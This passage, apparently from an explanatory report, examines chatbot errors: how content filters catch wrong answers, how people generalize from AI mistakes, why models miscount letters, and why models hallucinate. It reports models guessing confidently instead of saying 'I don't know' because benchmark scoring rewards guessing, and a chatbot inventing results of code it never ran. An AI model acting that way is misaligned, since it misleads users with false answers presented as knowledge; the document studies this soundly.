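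Some successful detections may have been accidental. When a system couldn't process a whole conversation, the team counted a failure as detected if the system flagged any message in it, including the user's. If a filter flagged an offensive question, the failure therefore counted as detected even if the filter didn't flag the chatbot's false answer. In the corrected conversations, the team checked only the chatbot's messages, so the same question couldn't cause a false alarm.

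The general-purpose models also had the advantage of reading whole conversations and using categories that the researchers had developed from these same incidents. GPT-4o had also drafted the corrected versions, though people edited them. A general model may also know enough history or geography to recognize a false claim about the world, but it wouldn't know a small shop's return policy unless someone supplied it. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

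The test also used only 68 conversations. With a sample that small, chance alone could move a result near 50% by about 12 percentage points in either direction, so the difference between Azure and Lakera may be due to chance. Le Jeune and colleagues advise against using the collection as a quantitative benchmark. They work for Giskard, a company that sells AI testing, so they have a commercial interest in showing that filters aren't enough. They have published the conversations and their code, so others can repeat the test.

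False alarms matter more in ordinary use, because most answers are fine. Suppose again that the shop's chatbot gives 1,000 answers a week and gets 50 wrong, and that each filter performs as it did in the test. The shop would see roughly these results:

| Filter | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 38 | 489 |
| GPT-4o, with the study's categories | 45 | 70 |
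| Azure AI Content Safety | 24 | 14 |

With LLM Guard, an employee would have to review more than 500 flagged answers to find 38 errors. The shop would probably get fewer false alarms than this, since the corrected conversations still dealt with provocative subjects. It would probably also catch far fewer errors, because a wrong return deadline contains nothing that a content filter is designed to detect. A filter that compared each answer with the shop's current rule would have a much better chance of catching such errors, if someone kept the rule up to date.

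## Experiments on what people conclude from an AI error

Unlike court records and incident reports, experiments can show how seeing an error changes what people expect from the next answer, because researchers choose which error each participant sees and ask for predictions. When the clothing shop's manager learns that her chatbot got the coat deadline wrong, she has to decide whether to distrust it on deadlines, on coats or on everything.

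### From one answer to another question

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments from people recruited online. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

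For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds. They later used it to predict reactions to 10,000 random pairs. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. The human data showed the same pattern. The model predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would probably affect expectations about metabolism, but that a right answer about a TV sitcom wouldn't affect expectations about arithmetic.

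Conclusions that would be sensible about a person can be wrong about a model. People who saw Llama-2 70B correctly track the positions of players in a soccer puzzle became more confident that it would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but it failed that one.

Because of such mistakes, a more capable model can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question, but its user may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If the user then gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it gets two-thirds of them right. The first model's user gives it only arithmetic problems, and it gets them all right.

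The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4 ranked first when right and wrong answers counted equally, but last when errors counted so heavily that a user would want 99% confidence before relying on the model. The scores in the second case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and were based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so that ranking may be due to chance. The expectations were also predicted by the small model rather than collected from people who had used the eight models.

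### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

People seem to assume that AI struggles with the same problems they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this "human projection". In their February 2025 revision, they tested it with 414 school mathematics problems, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, with about the same success rate on easy and hard ones.

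The researchers asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do on problems and 222 others to predict how a randomly chosen person would do. For every 10-point rise in the share of adults who failed a problem, predicted success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. These predictions were too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones.

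Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one more problem. The researchers estimated that a failure on a typical easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a typical hard one, and that a success on a hard problem raised them by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports projection in a different task, in which GPT-4o made decisions on a user's behalf. On average, people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to other people's choices than to the ones GPT-4o made.

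A mistake that no person would make can drive users away from a reliable system. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair equally useless, but one was a more understandable mistake. They illustrate the difference with an imagined parent who asks which car seat to buy. Answers about where to install the seat and about the best baby food are both useless, but the first is an understandable mistake and the second is strange.

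In one experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw either understandable or strange mistakes, then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49% of those who saw understandable mistakes and 39% of those who saw strange ones. Few used it afterwards (3.3% and 1.3%, or about 15 and 6 people). Raux said on the podcast Colloquy that Dewey's answers were helpful about 95% of the time, so a parent who left because of one strange answer probably gave up a useful source. A strange answer might still help Dewey's operator, since one about baby food could mean that the software had fetched the wrong document.

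### From one system to another

People also generalize from one system's failure to other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. Most of the studies were about errors in government services. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly care had been cut from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

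In the studies that compared averages in this way, the gap was about a third to two-thirds of a standard deviation. The gap was about as large among people who worked or had trained in technology as in two more general samples. In another study, participants' scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge made no detectable difference.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are much alike. When they told participants that the states' algorithms had little in common and were trained by different contractors, the rating fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. This nearly told participants how to answer, so it may not show how they would respond to an ordinary product description. Participants also gave their rating only after reading about a failure, so some may have expected less of algorithms before they read about it. However, the gap remained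 when the researchers told everyone that 35% to 40% of such calculations were wrong.

Whether people should generalize from one AI's error to other AIs depends on what caused it. If two shops' chatbots run on the same language model, they may share a gap in its knowledge. But if one chatbot erred because a page on its shop's website was outdated, the error is not evidence about the other shop's website. A manager who hears about a competitor's chatbot error therefore needs to know the cause before deciding whether to change her own chatbot.

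Overgeneralizing can harm users. Some participants read about an algorithm's failure and then considered applying for benefits that another algorithm would calculate. Others read about a person's failure and would be dealing with another person. The first group was less willing to apply. Not applying might spare them a wrong calculation, but they would also lose the benefits.

Human oversight also removed the gap. Participants rated the chance of a wrong decision at 5.39 when an algorithm would decide alone and 4.30 when a person would make the final decision with its help. But they were judging a description and didn't see whether the person caught any errors, so a shop could reassure customers by saying an employee reviews every answer, even if she approves them all.

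### Why some error boundaries are hard to learn

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used the term "error boundary" for the line between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong. A person and an AI system often have different strengths, so they do best together when the person knows when to take over. A more accurate system may therefore be less useful if its users can't tell where it fails.

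Some boundaries are simpler than others. If the shop's chatbot is wrong only about rules that changed this year, the manager can work out the pattern from a few errors and check answers about those rules. She would have much more trouble if it failed only on sale items ordered from abroad and gifts bought in a store.

If five yes-or-no facts about an order could matter, such as whether the item was on sale, there are 32 possible combinations. If a single fact determines whether the chatbot fails, there are only ten possible rules, because each fact could cause errors either when it is true or when it is false. If any set of combinations could fail, there are 2³², or more than four billion, possible rules. In that case, the manager can't tell for certain from an error on one combination whether the chatbot fails on any of the other 31, and may hear of only a few errors a month.

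If the chatbot answers the same question correctly only some of the time, she can learn how often it fails but can't draw a fixed line between the questions it can and can't answer. Even when she can draw that line, an update to the model or the shop's documents may move it. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors study of people working with AI, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

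How people respond to errors also depends on whether an automated aid gives false alarms or misses real dangers. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines this in a simulated task in which people use an imperfect aid to keep drones from colliding. In experiments of this kind, people tend to ignore warnings from an aid that gives many false alarms, and to keep checking for themselves when an aid that often misses dangers gives no warning. If a filter flags hundreds of the shop's correct answers each week, employees may start approving flagged answers without reading them.

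### Teaching people where a model fails

If people can't easily learn an error boundary from experience, someone could describe it to them. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A program grouped questions on which the model did well or badly and described each group. Studying these descriptions did not make participants' answers more accurate when they had the model's help.

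Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, repeated the lesson with the same descriptions. They measured how accurately people predicted whether the model would fail, whereas Mozannar and colleagues had measured joint accuracy, the share of questions that a person answers correctly with the model's help. In the 2025 study, 20 people judged 20 questions before and after the lesson, and 18 of them improved. The average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations.

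The two measures can differ because a person may recognize a likely error without knowing the right answer. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 four-option questions wrong, and a user spots 10 of the errors before the lesson and 20 after it. If she never doubts a correct answer, her predictions improve from 80% to 90% accuracy. But if she has to guess among the three remaining options whenever she spots an error, joint accuracy rises only from about 73% to 77%. At work she could look up the answer or ask a colleague, so better predictions might help her more than in this test.

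Stringham and colleagues didn't measure joint accuracy, so the contrast between the measures comes from two separate studies. Stringham's participants were doctoral students in language technology and the students' friends. Everyone judged the same questions twice and there was no untaught comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

The lesson also made people worse at predicting failures in some subjects:

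| Subject | Accurate predictions before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Where predictions got worse, people seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. The manager could make the same mistake if she learned that her chatbot "struggles with dates" and began checking delivery estimates, which it gets right, instead of return deadlines.

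The descriptions may also have been poor. Stringham and colleagues tested whether several methods could recover failure patterns that the researchers already knew. The 2023 program scored between 2.4 and 3.25 on a five-point scale. GPT-4o, when given the list of errors and asked what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5, so better descriptions may be possible.

With more accurate models, however, there may be fewer error patterns to teach users. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill they required and looked for skills on which a model got at least one problem in three wrong. After they set aside one skill as an outlier, GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who could always recognize problems requiring GPT-4o's weak skill, and never used the model for them,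 would still be exposed to almost 89% of its errors. Catching those errors would require a check that doesn't depend on knowing the pattern.

### Describing the model differently

Teaching people what kind of thing a language model is takes less work than mapping its errors. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues made three videos, each under five minutes, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In August 2025, 604 people watched one of the videos or none, then answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that divers could visit a sunken city and then that diving there was banned.

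The videos had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with Theta overall, but the machine video made its viewers more wary of contradictions. They agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all four groups, and with 87% of the consistent answers, compared with 85% across all groups.

This wariness might not prevent errors, because half of the self-contradictory answers reached the right conclusion and half of the consistent ones were wrong. Participants agreed with wrong answers at least as often as with right ones, since Chen and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer. A customer who had watched the machine video would probably still believe "You have 30 days", which contains no contradiction.

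Dreyfuss and Raux also varied how they described an AI system, presenting it either as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and text that appeared as if someone were typing, or as a "black box". Their 117 participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to the AI or to a person, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones.

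At the end, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best policy was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group. The stakes were small, since the best policy would produce an average of 14.4 correct answers on 20 problems, compared with 13.2 for giving the AI every problem. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box description also reduced the share who gave the AI every problem, but didn't increase the share who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many of those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people.

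A better understanding of a system can even make people less careful. *From Use to Oversight* describes an experiment in which 48 people wrote a cover letter with a writing assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. The researchers told some participants what the assistant did and others how it worked. Those who learned how it worked understood it better and found it more usable, but left more grammatical errors in their letters. The study is small, but it gives teams a reason to measure the errors left in finished work as well as employees' understanding of the system.

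### Where people put their checks

A person with limited time will check the answers they expect to be wrong. Suppose a team uses ChatGPT 3.5 on 100 of the easiest problems from Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment and 100 of the hardest. If the team shares the participants' expectations, it will expect 10 errors among the easy problems and 35 among the hard ones. By checking only the hard ones, it expects to catch 35 of 45 errors, or 78%. If the model gets about 18 wrong in each group, the team will catch only half the errors, even if its checking is perfect. Because it never checks the easy problems, it will see no errors there and may take this as confirmation of its expectations.

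The experiments probably understate this last problem. Participants in the mathematics studies learned at once whether the AI had succeeded, while the shop's manager usually learns of an error only if a customer complains. The participants also had little to lose, and many of the models were much weaker than current ones. But workers can compare many answers to similar questions and often know their subject, so they may learn limits of the AI that an online participant couldn't. The parenting study comes closest to ordinary use, but it measured whether people kept using a chatbot, not whether they caught its errors.

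The manager can test her expectations by also checking a random sample of the answers she considers safe. If 2% of them are wrong, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. At two minutes per answer, an employee can check the sample in three hours and 20 minutes.

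## Is tokenization why models miscount letters?

Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The word has three, but Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) recall in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that even the largest models used to answer two. The error is a good test of competing explanations because anyone can check the answer, and researchers can change a suspected cause and see whether models still miscount.

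People who call any false answer a "hallucination" would include letter miscounts, and so do some specialists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and the other chatbots' answers went as high as 7. The paper classes this as an "intrinsic" hallucination, meaning one that contradicts the user's own prompt. It also calls invented birthdays hallucinations, but attributes them to a different cause. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned a particular one can only guess, whereas it miscounts letters because it has failed to capture a pattern that does exist.

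Specialists more often blame tokenization. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that the model received "strawberry" as tokens, not as a sequence of letters. The two explanations lead to different safeguards. Someone who thinks the model made the number up might supply a document or tell it to be accurate, while someone who blames tokenization might type the word with spaces between the letters.

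### Adding up the letters in each token

GPT-4o splits "strawberry" into three tokens, according to Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*. GPT-4 splits it differently, as Rabe and colleagues show, but the r's add up to three either way:

| Model | Tokens | r's in each token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | st, raw, berry | 0 + 1 + 2 | 3 |
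| GPT-4 | str, aw, berry | 1 + 0 + 2 | 3 |

Tokenization hides letters from a model, but it doesn't make counting them impossible. A model has a limited vocabulary, so it could in principle store the number of r's in every token and add the numbers up. The total would always be right because each letter falls inside exactly one token. Boman (2026) proves this in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* for any text that its tokens reproduce when joined.

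The model has to get the count for each token right and then add the counts, and a mistake at either step could produce the famous wrong answer that "strawberry" has two r's. If it has learned that "berry" contains an r but not that it contains two, it gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. If it has the right counts but doesn't add them, it might output the 2 from "berry" alone.

Models have to learn the spelling of tokens indirectly, from their training text. This takes a lot of repetition, because GPT-4 must learn the spelling of each of the 11 versions of "apple" in its vocabulary. Still, models mostly succeed. The ones Fu and colleagues tested seldom reported a letter that wasn't in the word. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models could tell if a given letter appears in a word or random string. With four worked examples to follow, all five models that reasoned before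 answering were right at least 99% of the time. So a model can identify the letters in a token without ever seeing them separately, and the explanation in *From Tokens To Agents* is incomplete.

### Experiments that point in different directions

The strongest evidence against tokenization comes from changing how a string splits into tokens. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, had GPT-4o mini count the a's in random strings of a's and b's. They wrote each string in four ways. Spaces or commas put the letters in different tokens, though a letter often shares its token with the separator. Quotation marks around each letter give it a token of its own. The model either answered immediately or kept a running count, letter by letter. With strings of 10 to 20 letters, it gave the right answer this often:

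| How the string was written | Immediate answer | Step-by-step count |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| Spaces between letters | 46.2% | 58.4% |
| Commas and spaces between letters | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Each letter in quotation marks, with commas | 50.7% | 96.8% |

Giving each letter its own token raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and counting step by step raised it by about 16. Doing both raised it by 67, far more than the two separate gains combined. Counting step by step is of little use if the model can't identify the letters it is counting. On plain strings of 20 to 30 letters, it lowered accuracy to 9.1%, compared with 15.1% for immediate answers.

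The size of the effect depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, counting step by step, got 86% right on short plain strings and 93% on short strings with quoted letters. On strings of 30 to 40 letters, it got 51% and 87%. Random strings may exaggerate the effect, since a model has had more chance to learn the spelling of "berry" than of a chunk like "abaa".

Fu and colleagues used real words and reached the opposite conclusion. They asked eight models to count every letter in 10,000 words. GPT-4o made a mistake in 17% of the words, and most of the other models in more than half. Errors depended most on repeated letters. The correlation between errors and the number of repeats ranged from 0.45 to 0.72 across the models, while the correlation with the number of tokens ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. (A correlation of 0 means no consistent relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.)

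Fu and colleagues also looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word. Models made about as many errors when both copies were in the same token as when they were in different tokens, and the researchers conclude that tokenization isn't the main problem. But in both cases the letters are usually inside longer tokens. The comparison shows that adding up letters across tokens isn't especially difficult, but it doesn't test whether the models would do better if each letter were its own token.

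In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested seven models on a much larger collection of strings, each 4 to 10 characters long, and let them answer only with a number. The models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time on average. They found the position of its first occurrence only 44% of the time, and of its last occurrence 32%. The table gives the average correlation between a correct answer and several properties of the question. A negative correlation means accuracy falls as the property increases.

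| Property | Counting a letter | Finding its first position | Finding its last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Size of the correct answer | −0.31 | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| Length of the token containing the letter | Not applicable | −0.23 | −0.15 |

Counting accuracy depended on how often the letter occurred and hardly at all on the number of tokens. Long tokens did, however, make it harder to find a letter's position. For GPT-4o, the best model in the test, token length correlated more strongly with accuracy on both position tasks than any other property did. This makes sense, because counting the r's in "berry" requires information about how many the token contains, but not where they are.

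### Why correlations and interventions disagree

Fu and colleagues, like Uzan and Pinter, compared words that had all been tokenized in the normal way. Their correlations show which tokenized words are harder, but not how the models would do if the letters were visible to them. Similarly, if the clothing shop's chatbot retrieved last year's policy page for every question, the page couldn't explain why some answers were wrong and others right, even if removing it would prevent every error.

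The number of tokens in a word is also a poor measure of how much the tokenizer hides. If two words have the same length, the one with more tokens has fewer letters hidden in each token on average, but the model has more letter counts to add. These effects could cancel out.

Larni and colleagues found signs of both effects when they asked models to count all the characters in a word. Models that answered without reasoning or examples were right for 97.7% of English words that formed a single token, but only 46.2% of words with six or more tokens. Yet models did better on random strings than on words of the same length, even though the strings split into more and shorter tokens. Larni and colleagues attribute both results to tokenization. Length could also explain the first result, since words with many tokens tend to be long, but it can't explain the second so easily.

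Interventions that add commas and quotation marks make the input longer and unlike ordinary text, as Uzan and Pinter object, so any change in accuracy may come from the punctuation. A cleaner method, possible with open models, is to keep the text the same and feed it to the model as single-letter tokens. In Xu and Ma's *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), this didn't help models count letters in 500 English words. But *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did better with single-letter tokens on a set of tasks that included letter counting.

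The choice of words may explain the difference. The counting task in *Broken Tokens?* used strings of 5 to 10 characters that normally form one token, so the usual tokenization hid the individual letters. Xu and Ma sampled ordinary words, some of which the tokenizer would already have split. Words also rarely appear as separate letters in training data, so the unfamiliar format could offset some of the benefit of seeing them.

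Rabe and colleagues avoided this problem by training pairs of small models from scratch. They trained both models in each pair on the same data in the same order, but gave one the spelling of every token along with the token itself. In the largest pair, with roughly 800 million parameters, this raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%. Hidden spelling therefore causes some errors, at least in small models, but it can't be the only cause, because the model with the spellings still got almost three-quarters of the questions wrong.

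Boman explains that a successful intervention doesn't identify a single root cause, because the steps in a language model interact and changing one may make up for a weakness in another. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini often failed when it had only separate letters or only a step-by-step method, and nearly always succeeded with both. Someone who tried only one of the two could easily blame the wrong cause. For example, if the shop's manager puts spaces in an order code and the chatbot still miscounts, she hasn't ruled out tokenization.

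### A correct count that doesn't reach the answer

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Most of the models did little better. The basic Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models gave the three answers about equally often.

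The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activity. At the last token of the word, the probes recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers of the models, on words they hadn't seen in training. They could do this even when the model answered incorrectly. The final layers shifted probability away from the correct count and towards the answer the model usually gave. In one Qwen model, the last layer raised the probability of "1" by about 30% on average.

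If Datta and colleagues are right, these models can work out the letter count despite tokenization but fail to use it when they answer. However, a probe shows only that a researcher can extract the count from the model, not that the model could have used it. In the Qwen model, the probes also did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information seems to be lost by that point. The models were small and had to answer immediately, and larger models that reason first may behave differently.

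### How newer models do

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. By November 2025, the leading chatbots answered the original strawberry question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues still got ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini to make mistakes by varying it slightly. Gemini, for example, miscounted when they misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a parenthesis. Made-up words and other misspellings also caused errors. Their evidence is screenshots from a few attempts, so it doesn't show how often the chatbots failed.

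Rabe and colleagues also present signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. A manager who tests a new chatbot with "strawberry" may therefore learn only that it can repeat a well-known answer. A list of invented order codes would be a better test, and a short program can generate the codes and count their letters.

The October 2026 tests by Larni and colleagues are more systematic, but they cover only open models with up to 32 billion parameters and don't include counting how often a letter occurs. On the closely related task of counting all the characters in a word, the five models that reasoned before answering scored between 96% and 100% when given four examples. None of these models scored above 6.75% at copying out the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words.

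Stronger models have appeared since Rabe and colleagues took their screenshots. Much smaller models now handle single words well, so the strongest models of late 2026 probably count letters in ordinary words almost perfectly when they reason first. Strange spellings and long texts are more likely to cause errors.

### Which fixes work

A fix for letter counting can make the letters visible to the model, make the model count in steps, or move the counting outside the model.

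| Fix | Makes the letters visible? | Makes the model count in steps? | Result in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a document | Only if the document spells the word out | No | Not tested in these studies |
| Rewording the prompt | No | No | No improvement in Xu and Ma |
| Typing the letters separately | Yes | No | From 30% to 51% in Zhang and colleagues; no consistent gain in Xu and Ma |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Yes, if the model spells the word out | Yes | GPT-4o rose from 82% to nearly 100% in Xu and Ma |
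| Running code | Not needed | Not needed | Programs solved the tasks in Xu and Ma |

Retrieval is poorly suited to preventing letter-counting errors. It can address a hallucination by supplying a fact that the model lacks, but here the user has already supplied the word, and a dictionary entry for "strawberry" would also reach the model as tokens. A page stating that the word has three r's would help only with that question.

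Telling the model to be accurate has the same weakness, since it doesn't reveal the letters or add a step to the calculation. Xu and Ma found that neither four paraphrases of each question nor a version improved by Claude solved the problem, but they didn't test this exact instruction.

Typing the letters separately follows directly from the tokenization explanation, but it works reliably only when the model also counts in steps. A model can do both by reasoning step by step. When it writes "s, t, r, a, w" and so on, it usually produces each letter as a separate token, and those tokens become input for what it writes next. It can then keep a running count. This could help whether the problem was hidden letters, poor addition or a habit of answering "1", so its success doesn't show which explanation was right.

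Reasoning doesn't always help, though. Larni and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether strings read the same backwards. Given four examples, it was right 95% of the time without reasoning and 89% with it.

Developers can also train a model on counting problems, but the skill may not carry over to similar tasks. Xu and Ma trained a Llama 3 model to count how often a letter occurs in a word, which raised its accuracy from 35% to 70%, but its accuracy at counting the distinct letters in a word fell from 58% to 35%.

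Running code is the best choice under any of these explanations. The model writes a one-line program, and the computer counts the characters. Xu and Ma found that models specialized in programming could write code that solved the counting tasks, though they often failed when answering directly. The model still has to copy the word correctly into the program, and it might "correct" a misspelling such as "strawberrry". The product must also actually run the program, because a chatbot that can't run code may invent the result, as the user playing the chess-like game discovered.

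If the text is already in a form field or a database, a program can count its characters without the model. The shop could check the length of an order code this way before the code reaches the chatbot, which would also prevent copying errors.

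## Why models state falsehoods and what document retrieval fixes

Giving a chatbot documents will fix the false statements it makes because it lacks information, but not all false statements have that cause. No program can work out a shop's return rule the way a short program can count the letters in an order code, so someone has to supply the rule. When a chatbot gets such a rule wrong, people often assume that it lacked the information and that documents will solve the problem.

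*Hallucinations in LLMs* groups the causes by whether they arise in the training data, in training or when someone uses the model. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, divide the process into six stages, from collecting data to generating an answer. These surveys show which causes researchers have proposed, but not how often each one produces an error. A document would help with only some of the main ones:

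| Cause | Example | Would a document help? |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is rare or missing in the training text | The birthday of someone little known | Yes, if it contains the fact |
| The fact changed after training | A new return deadline | Yes, if it is current |
| The training text repeats a falsehood | A conspiracy theory | Yes, if the model follows the document |
| The model guesses instead of declining | A date offered with no basis | Only if it contains the answer |
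| The model reasons badly | 5 + 5 × 5 = 50 | Usually not |
| The question is ambiguous | The user means landlines, and the model describes cellphones | No, the model has to ask what the user means |

An error can have two of these causes at once. The clothing shop's chatbot may never have learned the 60-day rule, but it also answered "30 days" instead of saying it didn't know. Either giving it the rule or making it more likely to decline would have prevented the error.

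### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can only guess a birthday it hasn't learned, because birthdays follow no pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argued that a model that predicts text well should therefore produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

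Their result concerns base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. It assumes that every statement in the training text is true. For facts without a pattern, the model's error rate will almost certainly be at least

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training statements, s is the share that give a fact found nowhere else in the text, and m is the number of possible wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns a probability of 70%.

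Facts that appear only once matter because they indicate how many similar facts don't appear at all. By Alan Turing's estimate, if 20% of the birthdays in a large sample of text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text will be new. If a model trains on a billion such statements, and each birthday has 364 wrong answers, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point. A perfectly calibrated model would then get at least about 19% of the birthdays wrong.

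Cleaning the training data therefore wouldn't end hallucinations. The engineering students who blamed gaps in the data were closer to this explanation than those who blamed errors in it, although models also repeat such errors.

The result still allows for AI products that never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do simple arithmetic, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no false statements, though few people would find it useful. Developers also train base models further before releasing them, partly to reduce falsehoods, so the falsehoods that remain need a second explanation.

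### Why models guess instead of declining

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers attribute this kind of guessing largely to the way developers train and score models.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by declining to answer. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a one in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. A developer who selects models by these scores will tend to favor those that guess.

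Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points. With a chance p of being right, a guess then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. Declining always scores 0, so a model should answer only where the expected score in this table is positive:

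| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point if wrong | Lose 9 points if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −6.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but perhaps less than it gave a fairly good answer containing a falsehood. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same flaw in four other widely used tests, but notes that the incentive to guess is weaker when a model has to write its own answer. A random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time, while a random line of computer code almost never works.

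Two OpenAI models show how a score can hide guessing. Kalai and colleagues compared them on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row applies a one-point penalty to the published percentages:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score per 100 questions, 1 point off for each wrong answer | −51 | −4 |

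Under the usual scoring, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The models differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that scoring caused the guessing. A more direct test is to change the reward during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

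Some testers have begun to penalize falsehoods. In its version of one legal test, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

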